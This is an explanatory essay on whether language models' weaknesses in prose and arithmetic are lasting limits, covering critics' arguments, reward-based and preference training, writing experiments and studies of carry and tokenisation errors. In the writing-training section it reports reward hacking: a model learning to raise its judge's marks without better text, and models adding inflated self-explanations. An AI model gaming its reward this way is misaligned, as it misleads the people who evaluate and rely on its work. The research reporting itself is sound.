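Marcus's conclusion is narrower than his tone suggests, because he wrote that "some kind of hybrid may well work". A chatbot that sends its sums to a calculator is a hybrid, so its correct answers do not refute him.

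### Chiang on copying and choosing

Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer, argued in two New Yorker essays that chatbots' writing has built-in limits. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a Xerox photocopier that saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of a floor plan only once. As a result, three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres. The copy had lost information but looked sharp. Chiang thought that training a language model similarly compresses the text of the web into much less space, and that the model fills the gaps by interpolating from what surrounds them. In his view, readers don't notice the loss because the result is fluent.

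Arithmetic was one of his examples. The best way to compress a million sums would be to work out the rules and store a calculator program. GPT-3 had evidently not done this, since it correctly answered only 10 per cent of five-digit additions and subtractions and seemed not to carry the one.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, replied that a language model's compression is different from a JPEG's. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the model adds randomness back when it produces text. Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, also treats compression as a short description of a whole distribution, from which little can be inferred about how well any single text survives. A model of the distribution can produce sentences that nobody has written, though they may be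 dull, while a JPEG can only return a worse version of an existing picture.

Chiang wrote that his comparison would no longer apply once models produced text good enough to train new models, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough. Training on checkable rewards comes close to meeting that condition in mathematics, because a model learns from solutions it has written itself. But a program sorts the right answers from the wrong ones, which adds information that the model's text lacked. The success of this training therefore does little to show that a model's unsorted prose is as good as the text it learned from.

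*Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024) argues that a writer makes something like 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story, while a person who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. In Chiang's view, the model has to make the remaining choices, either by averaging those of other writers, which produces bland writing, or by imitating one writer, which produces derivative writing.

Wong (2024) objected in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* that neither effort nor the number of choices defines art. One Dadaist collage was made by pasting strips of paper where they fell, and Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. These are good counterexamples to the definition, but they weaken the prediction less, because a story full of commonplace choices would be dull whether or not it counted as art. "Average" isn't quite right either, since the software never averages whole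 stories. Always favouring likely words could have a similar effect, though, and readers can test whether it does.

Chiang's other main claim cannot be tested in the same way. He argued that a chatbot is not using language, because it has no intention to communicate. Writing better prose would not give it that intention, so better stories from a future release could not count against his claim. The claim may be true and important, but it is about what language and art are, and a publisher can't use it to predict how much readers will like next year's stories.

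Chiang also gave a commercial reason. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to get the 20 he exhibited, and later releases did not give him comparable results. Chiang suspected that OpenAI was not trying to serve such users, because few people want a product that takes months of work. A competitor could choose to serve them. Chiang allowed that computer programs might one day do anything a person can do, but he did not expect it within the next few years.

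In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, the critic Henry Oliver (2024) agreed that AI was writing poor poetry but not that Chiang had explained why. Chiang thought the nature of the technology was the obstacle, whereas Oliver found it mysterious that a technology so capable elsewhere had made such bad progress in art. Oliver's caution seems right if the bad poems are the only evidence, because they are equally compatible with unsuitable training, a lack of good examples or a developer that doesn't care much about poetry.

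### Hoel and the missing move

In *Bits In, Bits Out* (2026), the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel argued that in the six years since GPT-3, language models had written nothing comparable to AlphaGo's "move 37", even though they are trained on text. AlphaGo played that move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts first took it for a mistake and later admired it. Hoel thought that if language models were a new source of intelligence, good writing should have become plentiful. Instead, he saw mostly stilted emails and posts, along with some real help with research and editing.

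Hoel cited research on Amazon ratings, which found that the average book got worse after 2022. The top 1,000 books in each category improved somewhat, and the top 100 did not change. He saw this as what to expect from a tool, whose results depend on what people put into it. In his account, models are imitators and are shallow when nobody tells them whom to imitate. He added that their first drafts are often better than their last, so they cannot even improve a five-paragraph essay by revising it.

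The book figures are weak evidence about the models. When more people can easily produce a book, the average can fall even if each model writes better than the one before. The top ratings depend on fame and marketing as well as prose. The claim about drafts is more useful because anyone can test it by asking a new model to revise an essay five times and having readers compare the versions without knowing their order.

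A better explanation for the lack of such a move in chatbots' writing, suggested by a reader's comment under Hoel's essay, is that good prose is hard to check automatically. Every game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo could try an odd move in games against itself and learn whether it helped it win, but a novel has no such result to show whether a strange sentence worked.

This also weakens the last step of Hoel's argument, which extends writers' experience to other fields. He predicted that the 100 best mathematics papers of 2030 would not look spectacularly different from those of 2020, while a flood of poor papers would bury the rest. If chatbots' writing has lagged because no program can check it, its record is a poor guide to mathematics, where programs can check proofs.

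### Five kinds of limit

A "built-in" limit may lie in the model's architecture, the training objective, the data, the setting in which someone uses the model, or the developer's priorities. Some of these limits last longer than others.

| Where the limit lies | What would show it | How lasting it is |
|---|---|---|
| Setting: no written working, no tools, one attempt | The same release succeeds once it may write out steps or use a calculator | Ends as soon as the setting changes; may persist where time or cost rules out long working |
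| Developer's priorities: nobody has tried to build the skill, or another aim came first | An older or rival model of similar ability does better, or the skill declines while others improve | Can end at the next release, or get worse, depending on what customers want |
| Data: too few suitable examples | Errors occur mostly on rare material, and more examples remove them | Short where a program can generate examples; long where people seldom write the material down |
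| Training objective: the model learns to do something other than the task | The same architecture succeeds on similar data after a different kind of training | Lasts until someone finds a better method, at a time that is hard to predict |
| Architecture: no setting of the parameters would do the task | A proof, or failure at every size after many kinds of data and training | Lasts as long as developers keep the design, unless a change of setting gets round it |

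A weakness can have more than one of these causes. The architecture limits how much a model can compute for a single token, but this limit matters most when the model doesn't write out its working, as the running totals showed.

The architecture probably doesn't explain the failures on larger multiplications that Dziri and colleagues reported, since a transformer can express the task. Training on more examples of the same sizes did not help. The remaining possible causes are the range of sizes in the data and the training itself. A good way to separate them is to keep the architecture and the problems the same and change only what the training rewards, as an experiment described in the arithmetic section does.

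Chiang's prediction that models will write bland, averaged prose is mostly a claim about the training objective. If it is right, a model should still write blandly even with plenty of good books to learn from. Researchers have begun to test this by training models further on individual authors' books. Miller's trouble with later versions of DALL-E looks more like a matter of priorities. The lack of an intention to communicate fits none of the five, because it is not a failure on any task.

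The same distinctions affect how much weight to give a weakness that persists across several releases. If three releases differ mainly in size, a failure found in all of them is evidence that increasing size will not fix it, but very weak evidence that a fourth release, trained in a new way, will fail too.

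## The case that progress depends on whether answers can be checked

Reasoning models such as o1 came from training that rewards answers that can be checked. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this training as the major new stage in building language models in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). People who hold the third position, that progress depends on whether answers can be checked, think it explains why mathematics has improved more than writing. If they are right, whether answers can be checked is a better guide to future progress than how many releases a weakness has lasted through.

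### How training on checkable rewards works

Suppose a developer has a contest problem with a known answer. One round of training on it goes like this:

1. The model writes eight separate attempts.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Say that two attempts are right.
3. The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group. This number is called the advantage.
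4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two right attempts more likely and those in the six wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, give the usual formula for the third step, where R is an attempt's reward:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces rarer successes more strongly. It also limits how much a single update can change the model.

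If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Some developers therefore discard such problems and keep those the model solves only some of the time.

The program checks only the final answer, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in a bad step that happened to lead to the right answer.

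### How preference training works

Where there is no answer key, as with a story, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number r, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the numbers are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's number is higher by 1, it predicts that 73 per cent will prefer A. The reward model can then score new answers that nobody has read, and the developer can run the same kind of update with r in place of 1 or 0. The algorithm works with any number, so the result depends on how closely r follows the quality of the answer.

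Averaging people's choices can favour safe prose. For example, ten readers might each give a plain story 6 out of 10, while four of them give a stranger story 10 and the other six give it 3. The plain story would have the higher average, 6 against 5.8, and would win a vote by six to four, even though the stranger story is the only one any reader loved.

Training towards a single score can also make answers uniform. If one kind of story scores slightly higher than four other kinds, training keeps pushing the model towards that kind, and the reward does not depend on whether other users have already received similar stories. Reaching the same correct answer every time does no harm in mathematics, but uniformity may make stories less varied, which a later section examines.

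A third problem is that reward models often give higher scores to longer answers. Jia and colleagues also describe "over-explanation", in which a model adds a long explanation of how well its text meets the request, even when the text doesn't.

Nathan Lambert, who helps to train the open Olmo models, listed further causes of mediocre AI writing in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. Style competes with helpfulness, clarity and honesty in training. Workers who are paid per item have a reason not to spend long on a rich or difficult answer. Developers also train models to stay neutral, while Lambert thinks the best writing has a clear opinion. He has first-hand experience of this training, but he reported no experiment that separates these causes.

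### The argument from verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He began with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. Checking every claim in an essay, by contrast, can take longer than writing it. Wei named five conditions that make a task verifiable, and a contest problem meets them much better than a short story does.

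| Wei's condition | Final answer to a contest problem | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | No, readers disagree |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Only with a model judge; a person needs minutes |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | Only with a model judge |
| The mark follows quality closely | Mostly, though a lucky guess earns full marks | Uncertain |
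| Answers can be ranked from better to worse | Not singly, but success rates can be averaged | Yes, though readers rank them differently |

Wei also predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. The word "solvable" makes this hard to refute, because a supporter can say that any problem still unsolved was not solvable. His main evidence was that AI has solved most benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to check, as Wei noted, so there are few hard-to-check ones for comparison.

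Karpathy argued in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one. Skills that can't be practised this way have to come from imitation or from what he called the "neural net magic of generalization", meaning that training on one thing happens to improve another. He named creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag.

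Some tasks can be made easier to check, however. Wei pointed out that people can do some of the checking work in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests for a computer program. Whether anyone can do the same for prose is an empirical question.

### Lambert's textbook

In August 2026, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* that models had stagnated at writing. He had just finished a textbook on RLHF, and in 2024 he had worried that chatbots would make a non-fiction book look foolish by the time it came out. Two years later, some of the models best known for their prose were old ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Over roughly the same period, models had gone "from okay to superhuman" at coding and mathematics.

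His complaint was mainly about long explanatory writing, which he had expected to improve along with general intelligence. GPT-5.5 Pro found small typos throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, and Claude was useful for editing. A few model-written sentences, well under 1 per cent of the book, were good enough to keep. But when he asked for a whole chapter, the result had confusing wording, muddled organisation and random conceptual errors. He estimated that a model could save an author 10 to 20 per cent of the effort.

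Lambert thought the trouble was that models handle one sentence, equation or section at a time and are bad at going back to fit the parts together, so their errors compound. He wrote that models had the same problem in mathematics and code until training on checkable rewards greatly reduced it. He expected larger models to make fewer small mistakes but not to become much better at using what they know.

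He also argued that nobody had made good use of extra computation at answer time in writing prose. When he asked Claude Fable 5 for a great poem about a goldfish, it answered quickly. Asked how it had worked, it described making a minimal plan and then writing the poem in one pass. He suggested it would be better to make a model work at length and use other models as judges before it answers. He expected this to help, but not to multiply the model's ability.

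Lambert forecast that people would still do much of the work on the best textbooks in two to five years' time, and that models would master long non-fiction before creative writing. He also doubted that models could solve broad, open-ended research problems on their own if they couldn't organise established knowledge.

These are one expert's impressions from one book, and he did not have readers compare chapters blind. The goldfish poem is also weak evidence, since a model's account of how it worked may not match what it did, and a quick request may get a quick answer. The essay predates GPT-6 Astra and the releases that followed it. Its conclusion about science is the least well supported. Like Hoel's forecast about mathematics papers, it relies on a weakness in prose, which is little evidence about work that a program can check.

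### Training models to write

If the strictest version of the third position is right, training without an answer key should barely improve prose. Several research groups have tried such training, with a model judging the output instead.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to write 1,000-word stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, read each story, discussed its merits and gave it a mark out of 100. They used these marks to make the same kind of update to Qwen3-8B as in mathematics. After roughly 100,000 marked stories, the average mark for stories written from a separate set of prompts had risen by 39 points. Opus's marks for the same story typically differed by only a few points, so chance does not explain the gain.

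Further training made the model's stories increasingly alike, and Ye and Benton had to stop the training by hand. When Qwen3-8B acted as its own judge, it achieved only 8 per cent of the gain, about three points. Within a few hundred updates, the marks it gave itself were still rising while those from Opus were falling. Researchers call this over-optimisation, meaning that the model has learned to raise its judge's marks in ways that no longer improve the text.

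Ye and Benton then tried to improve the weak judge. A written rubric based on Opus's marking raised the gain to as much as 35 per cent of the full amount, but rewriting the rubric later in training added little. Training the weak judge on Opus's full comments achieved about 80 per cent of the full gain with at most a twentieth of the expert marking. A judge trained only on the marks was much easier for the writer to mislead.

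No people read the stories, and Opus both supplied the rewards and measured the result. The 39-point gain therefore shows that Qwen3-8B learned to write stories that Opus rates highly. The gain was also a form of catching up, since a small model was trained on a larger model's judgments. A developer with the strongest model on the market has no better model to use as a judge, so it has to use one of about the same strength, or people.

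Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, used a judge no larger than the writing model and trained it on people's choices. They started with about 30,000 pairs of texts and kept about 10,000 with the clearest preferences. The judge learned to write out principles and a critique before scoring both texts in a pair. In each round of training, the algorithm picked one of the writing model's attempts at random, and each of the others earned +1 if it beat that attempt and −1 otherwise. On a separate reward model's scores, the writing model improved more steadily than one trained with an ordinary preference score, and it was less prone to exploiting its judge. So a judge of similar size can work if it is trained on people's choices, though the improvement was again measured by a model.

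A rubric can also supply the reward directly, as in *Writer-R1* (2026). A model scores the text on each item, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum. A story that scores 7 out of 10, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 10 would get 17/25, or 0.68. If the model's reply contains no valid scores, the software gives the story 0.4 by default. Each item's score is still a model's opinion, even though the reward looks as precise as one from an answer key.

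Imitation may do more than any of these rewards. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a creative-writing benchmark that a model judge marks out of 100. It scored 55.0 at first, 78.5 after learning to imitate about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 83.6 after further preference training. Imitation, which Karpathy called one of the "weaker means", produced most of the improvement. GPT-4o, a far more capable model overall, scored 77.8. The small model may have become better than GPT-4o at creative writing, or the judge may give high marks too easily.

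### More computation at answer time

Since working at greater length has helped so much with calculation, researchers have looked for a similar effect in prose. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), models that planned before writing a long text began training with lower scores from a reward model than models that answered directly, but finished with higher ones. Their plans also grew longer during training.

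Bhaskar and colleagues compared six pairs of models whose training differed only in whether the models wrote out their working. Writing out the working raised the creative-writing score in five pairs, by 0.7 to 4.8 points, and lowered it by 3.3 in the sixth. It raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, in all six pairs, by 3 to 13 points. So it usually helped creative writing, but only modestly, at least in small models.

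The best evidence from human readers comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. They trained a judge on paragraphs written by a model and edited by professional writers, treating the edited version as the better one. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote a total of 100 drafts, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing. Versions of the same models, trained on the professionals' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the judge picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each text: the draft, the judge's choice, and a revision picked at random from those the judge had scored at least as high as the draft.

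The judge's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among revisions. The experts agreed with the judge's preferences 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent of the time when its scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

This counts against the strong form of Lambert's claim, because extra computation produced paragraphs that professionals preferred. It doesn't refute his point about chapters, since the judge was trained on passages of 150 to 400 words. The trial also tested only one number of revisions, so it can't show whether 200 would be better than 20. Chakrabarty and colleagues described the results as nowhere near expert writing.

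Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, tested something close to Lambert's suggestion of consulting other models. Three copies of a small Llama model, each playing a different kind of writer, drafted 300-word science-fiction stories and criticised one another's drafts. Each then revised its own story without seeing the others' revisions, which was meant to stop the stories from converging. GPT-4o gave these stories an average mark of 4.0 out of 5, compared with about 3.5 for stories by a single copy. Nine students also marked stories, but only ones from the new method, so their marks can't show whether readers would prefer those stories to a single copy's.

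### Whether mathematics carries over to prose

Developers might not need a judge of prose if training in mathematics also improved writing. In Interconnects' *How I Write*, Lambert said that a great test of AI progress is whether writing gets "pulled up" by all the training aimed at other skills.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone in two ways. One version learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions, and the other learned from checkable rewards. They gave both versions four tests that need little reasoning, covering conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting false statements.

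| Version of the model | Average on mathematics | Average on the four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Imitated solutions with long working | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitated solutions without long working | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| Learned from checkable rewards | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Training on checkable rewards did no overall harm outside mathematics, while training by imitation did a great deal of harm. But 60 per cent of the improvement on the four other tests came from the conversation test, and the score for following instructions rose by less than one point. None of the tests measured prose quality. The results show that mathematical training can help with other questions that have right answers, which is only part of what Lambert's test requires.

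Bhaskar and colleagues did test creative writing. They compared their models with several of similar size that other groups had trained on mathematics. The mathematical models did badly at both chat and creative writing, and Bhaskar and colleagues' models led by 10 to 25 points on average across four tests. But they had trained their own models on everyday requests, so the gap doesn't show that training on mathematics made the others worse. Some of the mathematical models had also learned by imitation, the method that caused the damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

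Being good at mathematics doesn't seem to give models good literary judgement either. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two texts, o1 agreed with human judges 51.7 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 46.0 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The later reasoning model o3 agreed 64.3 per cent of the time, so the weakness may not be permanent. So far there is little sign that mathematical training improves prose, and no good evidence that it necessarily makes prose worse.

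### Whether developers neglected writing

Writing may instead have lagged because developers put their effort elsewhere. In *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert argued that better prose would earn developers little money and that none would accept weaker mathematics or coding to get it. He said GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better than other models, but that OpenAI withdrew it almost immediately because it was slow and uneconomic. OpenAI's later remarks about GPT-5.2's prose, covered in the section on writing, are also relevant. By August 2026, Lambert no longer thought writing was "just ignored" and attributed the lag to the difficulty of the task and a lack of good training data.

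The experiments give some support to the claim that developers have neglected writing. If small research teams can improve models' stories and paragraphs, a large developer that made prose its main goal could probably do more. But most of those gains are in scores assigned by a model, and many came from small models learning from larger ones, so they don't show how much a leading model could improve.

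Difficulty and neglect are also hard to separate, because a skill that is slow to mark is slow to train. If a person took ten minutes to read and mark each of the roughly 100,000 stories in Ye and Benton's longest training, the job would take more than eight years of full-time work. A program can mark 100,000 contest answers in minutes. A company may give writing low priority simply because marking it takes so long.

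The clearest test would be for a developer to build a large model mainly for writing and have experienced readers compare its work with that of ordinary releases. Lambert expected someone to try this eventually, but doubted that the result would come close to the best human writers within a few years. If writing has lagged mainly because developers neglected it, prose could improve sharply in whichever release a developer concentrates on it, even after years of little change. If the main cause is the lack of a good judge, more spending will help only until the model learns to get high scores from a flawed judge without writing prose that readers like better.

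## Arithmetic: what changed between releases and why

Many published arithmetic scores are hard to compare between releases because it is unclear whether the model answered at once, wrote out its working or used a tool. Arithmetic should otherwise be the easiest skill to track, since a short program can generate as many new sums as a researcher wants and a calculator can check each answer instantly.

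### Answering at once

The record begins in 2020 with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 2,000 random problems of each kind and accepted only answers that were right in every digit. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones. Without examples, it got 34 per cent of the three-digit additions right, according to *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022). The examples probably did more to show GPT-3 what was wanted than to teach it addition, so some of its early errors came from misunderstanding the task.

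Memorization does not explain the successes, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Model size clearly mattered. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, got only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right.

Two later studies also gave models a few solved examples, then asked for immediate answers with no written working. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested thirteen newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

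| Model | Version | Problem | Right in every digit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Three-digit addition | 80% | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Five-digit addition | 9% | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Two-digit multiplication | 29% | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | Addition, seven to nine digits | 76% | Singh and Strouse |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Addition, seven to nine digits | 84% | Singh and Strouse |
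| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | Four-digit multiplication | 91% | Baherwani and colleagues |

The tests differ in their problems and in the number of examples, so the rows don't form a curve, but they show clear improvement. GPT-3 got most five-digit additions wrong, and three years later its successors got most additions of seven to nine digits right. In multiplication, GPT-4 solved only 59 per cent of three-digit problems in the 2023 test by Dziri and colleagues. Qwen3.5-397B did far better on longer problems.

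Some of the gain came without larger models. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, on simple additions and subtractions. It got all of them right, although this version had no further training for arithmetic or conversation. Two likely reasons are much more training text and a more consistent way of splitting up numbers, but the test cannot separate their effects.

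The Qwen3.5 model that multiplied so well scored close to zero on another of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, which nested five to seven arithmetic operations. This task may be so much harder to do in one go because each operation needs the result of the one before, whereas a model can compute the partial products of a multiplication in parallel. The study did not test this explanation.

Models may also have become better at using the computation they get. Baherwani and colleagues put meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, before the answer. On three tasks, this raised some models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy with other models or other filler. When Singh and Strouse padded sums with extra tokens in a similar way, GPT-3.5 did no better.

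### How a number becomes tokens

GPT-3's vocabulary came from an automatic procedure that gave common strings their own tokens. As a result, 710 might have a token while 711 did not, and the software could split one four-digit number into two pairs of digits and the next into a single digit and a group of three. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every number of up to three digits its own token and split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left.

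People group digits from the right, and the difference matters in addition. Singh and Strouse used the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Cut from the left, the numbers become

830 208 0 + 352 945 6 = 118 315 36

The last group of the answer has two digits, while the last groups of the two numbers being added have one. No group in the answer covers the same columns as a group in the question. With commas, the software has to cut the numbers where a person would:

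8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536

With commas, each group of digits in the answer depends only on the groups directly above it and a possible carry. When the request included eight solved examples, adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. On the 90 problems tested, commas took GPT-3.5 from 68 correct answers to 88, a gain of 20, while switching to GPT-4 without commas would have gained only eight.

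Singh and Strouse also tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, because commas might have helped for another reason, such as making the numbers look more like those in ordinary text. All of these worked about as well as commas. Separators did not help when the digits were still grouped from the left. When the examples showed the model repeating the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start.

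The errors followed a regular pattern. When the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping. When a final carry made the answer longer, as in the example, its accuracy without commas fell to 8.25 per cent. Nearly all its wrong answers to those problems had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made little difference. A person who found addition hard would be unlikely to make mistakes in this pattern, so a low score here reflected the format of the question more than the difficulty of the sum.

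OpenAI's later versions did not improve steadily. The accuracy of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 depended much less on how digits were grouped than the March version's had. GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, was slightly less accurate overall and again more sensitive to the grouping. Singh and Strouse suspected that Turbo was a smaller model, which would fit their view that larger models are better at overcoming awkward grouping.

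A more radical fix is to give each number a single token. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this. One earlier scheme represents a number as a set of waves of different frequencies. Adding two numbers then means multiplying their waves component by component, with no carrying, but multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues instead encoded each number as the string of bits that computers use for decimals. Small models trained with this encoding learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. The result suggests that some of the difficulty lies in how models receive numbers, which a developer can change without replacing the rest of the design.

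### Where long sums go wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. They told the models to write just the answer, and accepted a reply if any number in it was correct. Although the method of addition is the same at any length, every model without a code tool fell well below full marks as the numbers grew. Most were already making a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

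Most of the mistakes were of two kinds, and one small sum can show both. Take 472,638 + 315,264.

| | Hundred thousands | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Second number | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Carried in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Column total | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Digit written | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

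The answer is 787,902. The tens column adds up to exactly 10, so it only just produces a carry. If the model misses that carry, it writes 787,802. The hundreds column adds up to 9, just short of a carry. If the model carries anyway, it writes 788,902. Bie and colleagues call these close carry errors.

A misalignment error puts one of the numbers in the wrong columns. If the second number shifts one place to the right, the model in effect adds 4,726,380 and 315,264, which makes 5,041,644. Its answer then starts with 504164, and if the model stops after six digits, the answer has the right length.

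Close carries are hard for a program that writes from left to right. A pupil starts with the units and knows about each carry before reaching the next column. A model that answers at once has to write the thousands digit first, so it must already have worked out the carry from the columns to the right. Being off by one can change whether a column carries when it adds up to 9 or 10, but not when it adds up to 4 or 15.

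| Developer | Model | Misalignments and close carries as a share of its errors, from Bie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were in carrying, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no short group at the end. The grouping problem therefore still had some effect on a model released more than two years after GPT-4.

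About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so longer sums contain more of them. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first failure. The counts were often close to what the compounding-error formula predicts if mistakes are independent, most clearly for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, where few digits remain.

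The newest models tested came out in 2025, before the GPT-6 generation. The paper doesn't report their reasoning settings. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can write hidden working before a one-line reply, so some of their answers may not have been immediate. GPT-5's trouble with a single long addition suggests that it did little working in this test, since it had managed far longer calculations with its reasoning mode on in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment.

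Models start to fail at multiplication with much shorter numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36 this gives 4 × 4 = 16, and for two five-digit numbers without zeros it gives 10 × 10 = 100. In tests of Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and xAI models, accuracy often neared zero when this score exceeded 100. When the problems were given as pictures or sound, the models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, so the errors were mainly in the calculation.

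### Teaching a small model to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, built a tiny two-layer transformer to find out whether models fail at multiplication because of their architecture or their training. They first trained it on 80,800 examples, mostly multiplications of two four-digit numbers with their answers. It got fewer than 1 per cent of new problems completely right, although about 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct. Neither longer training nor a twelve-layer version helped. The model quickly learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the ones in the middle.

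The middle digits need the most information. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two numbers a and b. The running sum in column k is

running sum(k) = sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 47 × 86:

1. The units column is 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4.
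2. The tens column is 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84, so write 4 and carry 8.
3. The hundreds column is 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so write 0 and carry 4.
4. The thousands column contains only the carried 4, which gives 4,042.

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the column with the most digit products adds four of them to a carry that depends on six more. Ordinary training only penalizes the model for wrong digits in the answer. It doesn't show the model that it could get them right by keeping track of all those products, and the model settled into guessing the middle digits.

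Bai and colleagues then added a second objective. While producing each digit, the model also had to make the running sum for that column available inside its network, and training penalised it for errors in that number as well as for wrong digits:

total loss = loss on the answer + λ × loss on the running sums

A loss is a measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and λ sets the weight of the second loss. With this change, the two-layer model got 99 per cent of the problems right without writing out any steps.

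A different training method did slightly better, reaching 100 per cent accuracy. The model first learned from examples with full written working, and the researchers removed a few tokens of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. They found that the model's first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer then fetched the products needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers could also read the running sums from this model's internal values much more accurately than from those of the model that had failed.

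The same two-layer architecture stored and retrieved intermediate results after different training, which suggests that the failure came from the training objective, one of the categories in the earlier table of limits. The UChicago Data Science Institute's account of the research instead blamed the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve such results.

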